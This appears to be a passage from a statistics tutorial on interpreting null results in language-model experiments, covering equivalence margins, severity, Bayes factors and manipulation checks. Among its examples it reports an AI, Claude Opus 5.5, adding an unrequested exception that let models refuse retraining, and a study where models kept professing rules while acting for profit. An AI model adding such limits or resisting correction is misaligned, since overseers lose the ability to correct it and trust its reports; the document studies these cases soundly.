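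Even that number is too low for the 80% power Singh intends. With 0.84 in the formula, each of the two tests fails 20% of the time when the true difference is zero. The two tests never fail together, so their failure rates add to 40%, leaving 60% power. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises the requirement to about 3,800 problems.

Pairing still greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. If the fine-tuning team's two models disagreed on about 10% of shared prompts, as in the earlier example with 31 disagreements, the team could show equivalence within 5 points with about 350 prompts, instead of 1,100 per arm. A benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how many items are needed. Singh's formula gives 749 items for GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 2,164 for the easier MMLU, because compressed models usually disagree with their originals more often on MMLU.

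Singh also applied a 2-point margin to 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Among community-made models, mostly from 2023, 4.9% of comparisons showed equivalence, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69.2% showed neither. For newer models from one vendor, 77.7% showed neither. Better compression had made the differences smaller, but most tests were still too small to show that the difference was negligible.

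Carelessness can make an equivalence test easier to pass, and larger samples do not fix this. With the imperfect automated judge from the earlier example, a true fall of 6 points appears as a fall of 4.8. Given enough prompts, the team would declare equivalence within 5 points even though the real effect is outside that margin. The team should correct for the judge's errors before testing. It should also check that the tested model actually received the training, since two copies of an unchanged model will pass any equivalence test with enough data.

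### Where the margin comes from

The main objection to equivalence testing is that the researcher chooses the margin, and almost any result counts as equivalence if the margin is wide enough. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the loss, or prediction error, of language models that differ in how they route text among specialized parts of the network. Five of ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. Reporting results for several margins lets readers see how much the verdict depends on this choice, but somebody still has to decide which margin matters.

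The best basis for a margin is the decision that depends on it. Suppose the fine-tuned model will write 1,000 reports a month. A 5-point fall in the rate of false reports means 50 fewer each month, and the team can compare the work of catching those 50 by hand with the cost of training and maintaining another model. If the two are about equal, 5 points is a sensible margin. A company whose model reports on the safety of medical equipment would need a much smaller margin.

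*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its 5-point margin differently. It compares eight models on a score called fidelity deviation. These models differed from a separate "high-fidelity" group by 30 to 48 points, so a 5-point difference among the eight would be small by comparison. The study also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. Its argument for the 5-point margin is reasonable for choosing a model, but a difference can have serious consequences even if it is much smaller than another one.

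The right margin also depends on the baseline. Gringras notes that a 2-point margin means something different for a model that is safe 98% of the time than for one that is safe 70% of the time. A loss of 2 points doubles the first model's rate of unsafe answers, from 2% to 4%, but raises the second's from 30% to 32%. A margin for a rare harm should therefore be a fraction of the baseline rate, which makes it small in absolute terms, so testing it takes a large sample.

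Researchers should also choose the margin before they see the results, so that they can't adjust it to fit. This seems to be rare in claims about compressed models. Singh examined 16 such claims from papers, model descriptions and vendor documents, and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. Lack of data was a smaller problem, since ten of the eleven claims that Singh could assess numerically rested on enough items to test a 2-point margin.

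### When equivalence is an empty claim

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested whether language models solve long puzzles better when a prompt encourages them to reason at greater length. The puzzles require a model to keep exact track of a changing arrangement of items. The prompt raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points across twelve models, and an equivalence test supported the conclusion that the effect was smaller than 5 points. The researchers use this result to argue that the models fail on these puzzles because of a limit in their architecture rather than a preference for short answers.

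A 5-point margin is wide. The weakest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, solved 17.2% of the harder puzzles, so a 5-point gain would improve its score by nearly a third. In another condition, the researchers told the models the optimal number of steps, and Qwen's accuracy rose by 3.6 points. With enough data, that gain would also count as equivalent to no effect. In a separate fine-tuning test, Guo and colleagues had taken a 5-point gain as the sign of the rival explanation. They acknowledge that the fine-tuning test separates the two explanations more sharply.

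The other weakness is the sample, which had three runs per condition, all at temperature 0. The runs therefore differed only through small irregularities in the computing hardware and servers, so their close agreement is weak evidence of how much the effect would vary in other settings. Runs this similar give a very narrow interval, which fits inside almost any margin.

If the fine-tuning team trained three independent models per arm, with the variation between runs assumed earlier, its 90% interval would extend 7 points on each side of the estimate. That is too wide to show equivalence within 5 points. The team would need about twelve runs per arm for 80% power.

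Guo and colleagues had 5,000 puzzles per condition, which could have supported a paired test, but they did not keep the records linking each puzzle's results across conditions. They say their equivalence claim is only suggestive until someone runs a paired test.

### Bounds read off the data

A researcher who has not set a margin can still report which effects the data rule out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, use an exclusion bound, the smallest margin that would contain the 90% interval. It equals the distance from zero to the interval's farther end, which is 8.2 points for the fine-tuning team. A reader who cares only about effects of 10 points or more can therefore conclude that the method is not worth using, but the bound is too large to support that conclusion for a reader who cares about effects of 5 points.

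Zhang and Yang studied what happens when a newer version of a language model replaces an older one as a judge of research proposals. In one experiment, they gave both versions the same facts about each proposal to see whether this would reduce the gap between their scores. The gap shrank by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data rule out a reduction larger than 0.143. Since the original gaps averaged about 0.3 standard deviations, the facts did not close most of the gap, but they could have closed nearly half of it.

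In a smaller test with 33 proposals, the estimate was again close to zero, but the bound was 0.427. Zhang and Yang call that result inconclusive because 0.427 is larger than any smallest effect of interest they could defend. They also decline to describe their bounds as equivalence. They are right, because a margin taken from the interval will always contain the interval, so a test against it cannot fail.

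A very small exclusion bound can be strong evidence even if no margin was fixed beforehand. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Ferrara scored their answers by AUROC, the probability that a model's answer ranks a randomly chosen altered run above an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. Over 11,216 paired trials the score was 0.5007, and the data excluded an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara did not set a margin in advance, but hardly anyone would choose one that small. The bound applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers, and one model's stated confidence did separate altered from unaltered runs, with a score of 0.647.

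A margin proposed after the results are known falls between one fixed in advance and a bound read off the data. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activity of models that call software tools, tested a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed. The study used 98% intervals instead of 90% ones because making five comparisons raises the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence. It labels the analysis exploratory and does not claim that effects below 7 points are negligible. A margin chosen this late could not support a much stronger conclusion.

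### Small telescopes: judging a failed replication

A team that fails to reproduce a published effect may have no smallest effect of interest to test against, because the original paper never specified one. In 2015, the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed a rule for this case, comparing the original study to a telescope. If an astronomer reports a new planet and a much better telescope then finds nothing large enough for the first telescope to have seen, the original report loses its support, even though something smaller may still be there.

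The rule sets the threshold at the effect size that the original study had 33% power to detect, meaning the study would have missed an effect of that size two times in three. The second team then tests whether the true effect is smaller than this threshold. If it is, the original experiment was too small to study the effect properly, and its positive result was probably luck or an overestimate.

Suppose an earlier team had tested training on honest reports with 100 prompts per arm and found that false reports fell from 20% to 10% (p = 0.046). For 33% power at the 0.05 threshold, the true fall has to be

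δ = (1.96 − 0.44) × SE

because 33% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.44 standard deviations over its mean. With 100 prompts per arm and a baseline of 20%, this comes to about 7.9 points.

If we treat the fine-tuning team's experiment as a replication, it narrowly fails to rule out such an effect, because its 90% interval includes falls of up to 8.2 points. If the team used 600 prompts per arm and found the same rates of 20% and 17%, the interval would run from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 0.7. The team could then conclude that the effect is too small for the first experiment to have detected reliably. It still could not claim equivalence within its own 5-point margin, because the interval would include a fall of 6 points.

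Simonsohn recommends that a replication use at least 2.5 times the original sample, which gives it about 80% power to pass this test if the true effect is zero. Here that would be 250 prompts per arm. The 33% is a convention, and the threshold depends on the size of the first study rather than on how large an effect would be useful. If the original study was very small, the threshold is so high that almost any careful replication will pass. The team would then have good reason to disregard the first result, but it would need its own margin to decide whether the training is worth another attempt.

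## Severity and Bayes factors: how strongly a null supports "no effect"

An equivalence test gives a result for one margin. The fine-tuning team's test at 5 points was inconclusive, which does not show how strongly the data support the claim that the fall is less than 5 points, or a looser claim such as less than 10. The two main measures of that support are severity and the Bayes factor. Severity, a concept from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, is the probability that the test would have given a result less favourable to the claim if the claim were false. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

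### Severity and its formula

Mayo's principle has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding the claim's flaws (Mayo, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, 2026). The strong form is that data are good evidence for a claim that passes a severe test. According to *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006), a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. For example, a very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that a student has mastered the material, because a student who hadn't would be very unlikely to score so well.

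After a null result, the claim to assess is usually an upper bound on the effect. Let x be the observed fall in false reports, δ the true fall and δ₁ the bound. The severity of the claim that δ is below δ₁ is the probability of observing a fall larger than x if the true fall were exactly δ₁:

SEV(δ < δ₁) = P(Z > (x − δ₁) / SE)

Here Z is a standard normal variable. The calculation uses δ₁, the hardest case, because a larger true fall would have made the experiment more likely to show a fall above x.

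The team observed a fall of 3 points with a standard error of 3.2. For the claim "less than 5 points", the formula gives a severity of P(Z > −0.63), or about 0.74, which is one minus the p-value of 0.26 from the equivalence test against a useful fall. Severity is about 0.99 for "less than 10 points" but only 0.26 for "less than 1 point". It reaches 0.95 for "less than 8.2 points", which is also the upper end of the team's 90% confidence interval for the fall. So severity contains the same information as a set of confidence intervals, but gives a number for each claim someone might want to make.

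Mayo and Spanos treat severity as a property of the whole test, including its result and the inference drawn from it. They assign no probability to the claim, so the 0.74 is not a 74% probability that the effect is below 5 points.

They call the usual mistake with null results the fallacy of acceptance, and illustrate it with a character named Ms Rosy. She tests whether a mean exceeds 12, with a standard error of 0.2, and counts only sample means above 12.4 as significant. She observes 12.3 and concludes that the true mean is at most 12.1. The severity of that claim is 0.16, because a true mean of 12.1 would produce a sample mean above 12.3 only 16% of the time. With the same data, the claim that the true mean is at most 13 has a severity of 0.9997.

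### Why severity differs from power

Power depends on the cut-off for significance, so it is the same for every non-significant result. The team's experiment had 37% power to detect a 5-point fall. Severity uses the observed result in place of the cut-off. If the two models had misreported equally often in the experiment, the claim that the true fall is less than 5 points would have had a severity of 0.94. If the observed fall had been 5 points, which is still non-significant, the severity would have been 0.50.

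Power and severity can differ greatly. When Mayo and Spanos take Ms Rosy's test and suppose a sample mean of 11.8, the power to detect a true mean of 12.2 is only 0.169. The claim that the true mean is at most 12.2 still has a severity of 0.977, because a true mean of 12.2 would nearly always have given a sample mean above 11.8. For a non-significant result, severity is never lower than power. A null from a high-powered test is therefore good evidence against an effect of the stated size, as the statistician Jerzy Neyman argued in the 1950s, but a null from a low-powered test can still be useful evidence.

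Severity is calculated differently from the observed power that Hoenig and Heisey criticized, though the two can look alike. Observed power keeps the significance cut-off and assumes the true effect equals the observed one, whereas severity uses the observed effect as the cut-off and assumes the true effect equals the bound in the claim. In *Power and Severity* (2019), Mayo calls observed power "shpower" and complains that its critics often wrongly reject ordinary power analysis too.

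Severity also avoids the contradiction that arose with the Oslo and Lima laboratories, which both saw a 3-point fall. If Oslo's standard error is 2 points and Lima's is 3, the severity for the claim "less than 5 points" is 0.84 in Oslo and 0.75 in Lima. For "less than 1 point", it is 0.16 in Oslo and 0.25 in Lima. Oslo measured the 3-point fall more precisely, so its data should be better evidence against a large effect and worse evidence for a negligible one, and the severities reflect this.

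### When the procedure would have found nothing anyway

These figures assume that the team carried out the training properly. If a fault in the code had dropped every training example, the team would have compared two copies of the same model. Chance would then have produced a fall larger than 3 points about 17% of the time, even if proper training would have cut false reports by 5 points. The severity of "proper training cuts false reports by less than 5 points" would be 0.17 instead of 0.74, and testing on more prompts would lower it further. A null is weak evidence against a technique whenever the whole procedure, including the code and the grading, would probably have produced that null even if the technique worked.

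In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues apply this reasoning to research that compares people with deep neural networks. Many researchers infer that the networks recognize objects much as people do because the networks' outputs match human data. Bowers and colleagues argue that these studies fail even the weak principle, since they would not have shown the claim to be false if it were.

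Mayo describes one of their examples. People and networks learn to sort objects into categories that depend on how the parts are arranged, without being told the rule. Both then do well on new objects with the same arrangement. When the experimenters swap the positions of the parts, so that what was above is now below, people change their answers but the networks do not, apparently because they learned to use the parts alone. The first comparison found no difference between people and networks, but that null was poor evidence of a shared mechanism because a network that ignored arrangement would also have matched people there.

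Bowers and colleagues call the second comparison's outcome a negative result. Mayo would prefer "falsifying result", because an ordinary null fails to show an effect or, at best, limits its size. Here the network's failure to respond is informative because people's answers show that the swap could have changed the classification.

Bowers gives a more recent case in a reply to Mayo's post. Centaur, a model of human behaviour published in *Nature*, predicted data better than established cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. When Bowers and colleagues altered the tasks, Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, where people manage about seven, and could produce accurate responses with a reaction time of one millisecond. *Nature* declined to publish the critique, partly arguing that nobody should expect Centaur to match people in extreme situations. A second journal objected that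 the result might change with different training data. Bowers answers that another model might succeed, but the published one does not.

The central issue in that exchange is the difference between an implementation and a technique. Replying to a related article by Bowers's group, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in their title, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*. Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, also object to discarding deep-learning models for failing a checklist. A severe test can refute the claim that Centaur has a human-like memory, but to rule out every network as a model of memory, researchers would need tests that a better network would probably have passed.

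### Bayes factors for a null result

Severity concerns one claim at a time. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses, and for a null result the useful form is

B = P(data | no effect) / P(data | effect)

A Bayes factor of 4 in favor of no effect means the data are four times as probable if the method does nothing as they are if it has an effect. By a common convention, values above 3 are evidence for no effect, values below ⅓ are evidence for an effect, and values in between are inconclusive.

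The calculation is simplest when the rival hypothesis is an exact effect size. With the standard error still at 3.2 points, the team's data are about seven times as probable if fine-tuning does nothing as they are if it cuts false reports by exactly 10 points. B is 1 against a fall of exactly 6 points, because the observed fall of 3 points is midway between 0 and 6. B is 0.8 against a fall of exactly 5 points, so the data are slightly more probable under that hypothesis than under no effect.

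A theory rarely predicts an exact number, so researchers spread the prediction over a range and average:

P(data | effect) = ∫ P(data | δ) p(δ) dδ

Here p(δ) describes how plausible each effect size is if the method works. In 2009, Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues proposed a Cauchy distribution, a wide bell-shaped curve, as a default for researchers with no specific prediction. Researchers with a rough expectation often use the positive half of a normal distribution centered at zero, with its standard deviation set to the effect they expect.

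Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, considers Bayes factors easier to apply in this respect than power or intervals. With power or intervals, researchers must specify the smallest interesting effect, whereas with a Bayes factor they can use whichever parts of a theory's predictions are easiest to specify. The team may find it hard to justify 5 points as the smallest worthwhile fall, but it may know that similar training usually produces a fall of about 5 points.

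The choice still affects the answer. With the half-normal curve and an expected fall of 5 points, the team's B is 0.9. With an expected fall of 10 points it is 1.3, and if every fall from 0 to 20 points is equally plausible it is 1.9. All three values are inconclusive, so the team can report them all without defending any one choice. In general, the more a researcher spreads the prediction over large effects, the more a null favours "no effect". A critic could exploit this by claiming that a method's supporters predicted a much larger effect than they did.

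The table gives four non-significant results that the team might have seen. It assumes 300 prompts per model, a baseline rate of 20% and, for the Bayes factor, an expected fall of 5 points.

| Observed change in false reports | Power to detect a 5-point fall | Severity of "less than 5 points" | B in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 5 points | 37% | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Fall of 3 points | 37% | 0.74 | 0.9 |
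| No change | 37% | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| Rise of 3 points | 37% | 0.99 | 3.0 |

Severity and the Bayes factor both depend on the result, but they measure different things. If the models had tied, the data would have been fairly good evidence that the fall is below 5 points, but weak evidence for no effect rather than a small one. A tie with 3,000 prompts per model would have raised B to about 5.

*Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) shows that a null result with low power can still favour no effect, and that one with high power can favour the effect it failed to detect. The last row is an example of the first case. The second could arise with a 9-point fall, which the team had more than 80% power to detect. If they had observed a fall of 5 points, the result would not have been significant, yet the data would be 1.6 times as probable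 if the true fall were 9 points as if it were zero.

Published nulls are often inconclusive when researchers reanalyse them with Bayes factors. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* covers 55 non-significant effects from 12 studies. Eleven favoured no effect, two favoured an effect and 42 were inconclusive, although 26 of the 42 leaned towards an effect. *A Bayesian Analysis of Evidence in Support of the Null Hypothesis* (Brydges and Bielak, 2019) recalculated 195 non-significant tests from research on the psychology of ageing and found strong evidence for the null in only 7.69% of them.

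### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. If a positive result would make someone more confident that a method works, a null result must make them less confident, because their current confidence is the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely that result is. But the two changes need not be the same size.

Failing to find something is strong evidence that it doesn't exist only when the search would probably have found it if it did. Fossils are a standard example. Suppose palaeontologists have a 1% chance of finding a fossil intermediate between two species if the species share an ancestor, and a 0.01% chance if they don't. Finding one multiplies the odds of a shared ancestor by 100. Finding none multiplies them by about 0.99, which is very weak evidence against a shared ancestor.

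Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this account does not fit palaeontology and related sciences, where researchers appeal to missing evidence even though they had little reason to expect they would find it. Brewer thinks the appeal is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses. That is a good reason to follow up a null with further work, but a less convincing reason to believe that the effect is absent, since a null that was likely whether or not the effect exists is just as useful for finding faults in the experiment.

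The same reasoning shows how far one failed experiment should lower belief in a technique. Let W be the hypothesis that a workable version exists, meaning that some affordable version of training on honest reports cuts false ones by a worthwhile amount. Let s be the chance that the team's implementation is sound if W is true, and let power be the chance that a sound implementation gives a significant result. If the implementation is unsound, or if W is false, a positive result occurs only by chance, 5% of the time. Then

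P(null | W) = 1 − [s × power + (1 − s) × 0.05]

P(null | not W) = 0.95

Suppose the team starts out 40% confident in W, with s = 0.5 and power of 0.8. A null then has a probability of 0.575 if W is true. By Bayes' theorem, belief in W falls to

(0.4 × 0.575) / (0.4 × 0.575 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.29

One null result lowers the probability that the technique works from 40% to just under 30%. If the implementation has a 0.95 chance of being sound and the test has a power of 0.9, the same result lowers it from 40% to 9%.

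| Chance of a sound implementation | Power | Chance of a null if a workable version exists | Belief after one null, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 9% |

The first row uses the team's actual power to detect a 5-point fall. In the third row, belief falls only to 25% even with unlimited data, because doubt about the implementation limits what a null can establish.

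Repeating the experiment with the same recipe doesn't remove this limit, because if the recipe is unsound, every repetition will probably fail for the same reason. Four nulls from independently designed implementations, each with s = 0.5 and power of 0.8, would lower belief that the technique works to about 8%, but four nulls from teams that copied the same hyperparameters from one paper could lower it only to about 25%.

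Readers who start with different beliefs will end with different ones. After the strong null in the last row, someone who began at 80% would be at 38%, and someone who began at 10% would be at 2%. They can still agree on the Bayes factor of 0.95/0.1425, or about 6.7, against a workable version. For the weaker null with s = 0.5 and power of 0.8, the factor is only about 1.7.

### The dispute between the two approaches

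Both approaches draw on Karl Popper, who held that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute it. Rubin (2025) explains how they differ in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*. Popper measured severity by how much more probable the evidence is given the hypothesis and background knowledge than given background knowledge alone, a ratio much like a Bayes factor. Mayo thought this inadequate because it leaves out how researchers gathered and selected the evidence.

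Selective reporting affects null results too. Suppose the promoters of a rival method run the fine-tuning experiment three times and report only the smallest fall, 3 points. If the true fall is 5 points, the chance that all three runs show more than 3 is 0.74³, or 0.40. The severity of "less than 5 points" therefore drops from 0.74 to 0.40. A Bayes factor calculated from the reported run alone would not change. A Bayesian who knew about the other runs would include them, but readers could not tell from the published number that they exist. In Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, the psychologist Brian Haig raises this kind of objection, asking whether Bayes factors can provide strong tests of hypotheses if they cannot probe for errors.

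Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, criticizes formulas that combine a prior with power to estimate how many significant findings are false. Machete argues that nobody can know the prior in practice, and that the formulas treat power as one number even though it varies with the effect size. Both objections apply to the update on W. The 40% prior was an assumption, and power of 0.8 means little until the team says which effect size it refers to. Repeating the update with several values of each shows how much the result depends on them, but not which values are right.

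Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) argue in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that Mayo's version of severity neglects the research context and how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. In the team's experiment, a supporter who expects a fall of around 10 points takes a real risk, because a tie between the two models would favour "no effect" by about 3 to 1. A supporter who expects a fall of around 1 point risks almost nothing, because a tie would favour "no effect" by only 1.05 to 1. The severity of the claim "less than 5 points" would be 0.94 in both cases. Van Dongen and colleagues value severe tests because specific, risky predictions increase the evidence that a Bayesian test can be expected to yield.

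Mayo objects that Bayesians must account for every possible rival to a hypothesis, including rivals that no one has thought of. In *Error and Inference*, a review of a book edited by Mayo and Spanos, Robert (2011) replies that severity has the same problem, because it requires the probability of the data if the hypothesis is false. This probability is easy to find for a bound on a single number, because the team only has to calculate what a 5-point fall would produce. It is much harder to find for the claim that no workable version exists, because both approaches then need some account of what a workable version would be like and how often a team would implement it well.

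Mayo holds that researchers can build up to severe tests of a large theory by testing its local claims one at a time. Rubin reports an objection from Bandyopadhyay and colleagues that several claims together are never more probable than any one of them. A theory therefore becomes less probable as it contains more local claims, even if each one passes a severe test. For example, if a technique's failures on small, medium and large models are three independent claims, each 90% probable, the claim that it fails on all three is only 73% probable.

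Rubin replies that severity is calculated differently. If a false theory has a 30% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has less than a 3% chance of passing them all, so severity rises with every test. Rubin removed this passage from the published article after a reviewer objected that Mayo also uses likelihoods, but kept it in the preprint as a useful counterargument.

Both calculations are correct, but the objection is weaker than it seems. If each local claim started at 50%, all three together started at 12.5%, so a rise to 73% substantially supports the broad theory. But Rubin's reply works only if every test could expose a false theory. If the technique works on large models and fails on smaller ones, the tests on small and medium models will correctly find no effect, and only the test on large models can show that the broad claim is false. The false claim then has a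 30% chance of passing all three tests, the same as with that test alone.

A newer criticism is that more data does not always make severity more decisive. Glymour (2026), in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, shows that if the true effect lies exactly at the bound, severity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, however large the sample. If fine-tuning cuts false reports by exactly 5 points, a rule that accepts any claim with a severity above 0.95 will wrongly accept "less than 5 points" in 5% of experiments, whether the team uses 300 prompts or 300,000. Glymour's remedy is to raise the threshold as the sample grows. But the problem is confined to the bound. As the team adds prompts, severity approaches 1 if the true fall is 2 points and 0 if it is 8. An equivalence test has the same 5% error rate at its margin.

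Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, doubt that ordinary tests can express support for a claim, because p-values measure only incompatibility. Their alternative gives each claim two numbers, one for its plausibility and one for its support from the data. With the general version of their method, the claim that the effect is less than 5 points has a plausibility of 1 on the team's data but support of only 0.47. The claim that there is exactly no effect has a plausibility of 0.34 and no support, because a small nonzero effect always fits the data at least as well.

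In practice the philosophical differences often matter less than the size and quality of the experiment. Dienes and Mclatchie found that significance tests and Bayes factors often lead to the same conclusion, and the statistician Andrew Gelman combines the two traditions by building Bayesian models and then trying to falsify them. For the fine-tuning team, a severity of 0.74 and a Bayes factor near 1 are both too weak to justify dropping the method. Under either analysis, the team would also have to state how large an effect it has in mind, disclose any runs it left out, and give reasons to think its implementation was sound.

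## Whether the intervention took hold and the test could register it

The fine-tuning team can check whether its implementation was sound. For the measured rate of false reports to fall, the examples have to reach the model, the model has to learn from them, the test prompts have to leave room for improvement, and the grader has to detect any improvement. The team can test most of these conditions separately.

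### Measuring the direct effect first

A manipulation check measures whether an intervention had its intended direct effect, before researchers test its final effect. The team wants the model to report honestly on new prompts, but the direct effect of training should be that it reports honestly on the tasks in the training examples. If the model still misreports on those tasks, the training did not take hold, and a null result on new prompts provides almost no evidence about the technique.

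In the earlier calculation, the team began 40% confident that a workable version exists and gave its implementation a 0.5 chance of being sound. With a power of 0.8, a null result lowered its confidence to 29%. If passing a manipulation check raises the chance of a sound implementation to 0.8, the same null result lowers confidence to 20%. If the check fails so badly that the implementation cannot have been sound, confidence stays at 40%.

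The check has to measure the direct effect, because a related outcome can mislead. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models "Python 4", a made-up version of the programming language with rules such as ending every line with a double semicolon. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated only some of the rules. The models found workarounds for problems whose reference solutions used the other rules, so they got better at those problems and seemed to have adopted the rules. But when the researchers gave them problems that required one particular rule, use of the undemonstrated rules fell during fine-tuning.

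Sometimes the fault is in the training material. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, tells an anecdote about training a model on synthetic documents to make it accept retraining, even retraining it found objectionable. Consent stayed at zero at every dose, although the same method instilled every other unintuitive belief Lundqvist tried. Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the prompts for generating the documents, had added an unrequested exception that allowed a model to refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The documents therefore taught something close to the opposite of what the test measured. Lundqvist does not report a rerun without the exception, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

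Manipulation checks matter just as much when an intervention seems to do harm. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten language-model agents and varied how many were instructed to behave in an aligned way. As the number of instructed agents increased, the score on an index of harmful group behaviour fell in English but rose in Japanese, a reversal Fukui calls "alignment backfire". Across 16 languages, eight showed the expected fall and the other eight showed either no effect or a rise.

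To interpret these results, a reader needs to know whether the instructions led the agents to make more protective statements, such as defending a particular person or refusing to join in. If the instructions did not reliably do this in some language, Fukui could still conclude that adding them changed how the group behaved, since they were what varied. But it would be wrong to say that alignment backfired, because the agents had not become more aligned. A null result in that language would mean that the intervention had not taken hold. Fukui also separates defending individuals from appealing to group harmony, which can gloss over a harmful act. A check that counted both together could pass even if the instructions had only produced more talk of harmony.

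### Positive and negative controls

Drug regulators face a similar difficulty when a trial compares a new drug with an old one and finds no difference. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have worked in this trial because patients skipped doses or would have recovered anyway. ICH E10, a guideline that regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed in 2000, uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a trial lacks assay sensitivity, finding no difference proves nothing. This problem is common in conditions such as depression, where trials often fail to distinguish drugs known to work from a placebo.

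One solution is to give some patients the new drug, some a placebo and some an established drug. The established drug is a positive control, a condition in which an effect is known to exist. If it beats the placebo and the new drug does not, the trial was able to detect a working drug, so the new one probably isn't as good. If neither beats the placebo, the trial has failed as a test and provides little evidence about the new drug.

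The fine-tuning team could train a third model on honest answers to the test prompts themselves. This should nearly eliminate false reports on those prompts, so if the measured rate hardly moves, the team should suspect its training code or its grader. But this positive control only shows whether the test can detect a very large effect. A poor grader might register a fall from 20% to 2% and still miss a fall from 20% to 15%. To test for the smaller effect, the team could replace a quarter of the false reports in the original model's answers with honest ones and see whether the grader finds the 5-point difference. This second control checks only the grader, so the third model is still useful for checking the training.

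A negative control is a condition in which the proposed mechanism cannot operate, so any effect there must have another cause. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) shows how useful one can be. Midtraining is extra training between a model's general pretraining and the training that teaches it to act as an assistant. The researchers midtrained one copy of a model on documents about AIs that behave well and another on documents about AIs that misbehave, using about 340 million tokens (word fragments) for each. A third copy had no midtraining. All three then had the same training in reasoning.

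On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order, so the midtraining had affected them. On conversational tests, both midtrained models did at least as well as the third, and their scores were about the same on most of these tests. If the researchers had left out the documents about misbehaviour, they might have attributed the results to the examples of good behaviour. Since the two midtrained models scored so similarly, it seems more likely that any documents on the subject make alignment more salient to a model. On tests in which the models acted as agents, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

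### Floor and ceiling effects

An effect can also go undetected because the test leaves no room for improvement. In a floor effect, the behaviour is already so rare that even halving it removes only a few cases, as in the earlier calculation for AdvBench. In a ceiling effect, nearly every model already behaves well, so even an excellent method cannot improve the score.

Adding prompts helps with a floor effect, but using harder prompts usually helps more. With this in mind, Baines and colleagues designed their main test to make models choose between following rules and saving money. They adjusted the prices so that a model with no relevant midtraining would choose each about equally often, which meant the test could register a shift in either direction.

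### The Charter and the Coin

Their study tests whether midtraining can give a model principles that guide it where its later training is unclear or has gaps. It is set in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading runs to crews. One set of documents describes clerks who follow the Charter, a list of rules that never mentions price. To qualify under the Charter, a crew must have enough skill, the right specialty and fewer than three runs that week. Among the crews that qualify, the Charter favours those that have had less work. A rival set describes clerks whose motive, which the researchers call Coin, is to maximise profit, so they hire the cheapest crew.

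Baines and colleagues gave one copy of each model the Charter documents, another the Coin documents, and a control copy the same amount of unrelated text. After some general training in following instructions, they gave every copy 8,192 example assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. These ambiguous examples teach the task without showing which motive is right. The test used cases in which the two motives lead to different crews.

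With GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) and 190 million tokens of midtraining, the Charter copy followed the Charter in 90% of test decisions, compared with 37% for the control copy and 5% for the Coin copy. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, replacing 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones in which the clerk broke the Charter to save money. After this change, the Charter copy followed the Charter only 13% of the time.

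A manipulation check rules out the simplest explanation, that the model had lost its knowledge of the rules. The researchers gave both versions of the Charter copy a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each of the seven rules for choosing a crew. They also asked both versions how they would pick a crew and whether they would put a rule ahead of profit in other situations. The version given the 164 examples answered the quiz about as accurately as the other version, and its other answers supported the Charter about as strongly. An evaluator who only questioned the two models would have missed the difference in their behavior.

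This check shows that the model retained the knowledge, but not that it retained the motive. Before training on the profit examples, the Charter copy was 53 points above the control, so the documents had clearly influenced behaviour. The midtraining therefore took hold, and the later training overrode most of its effect on choices.

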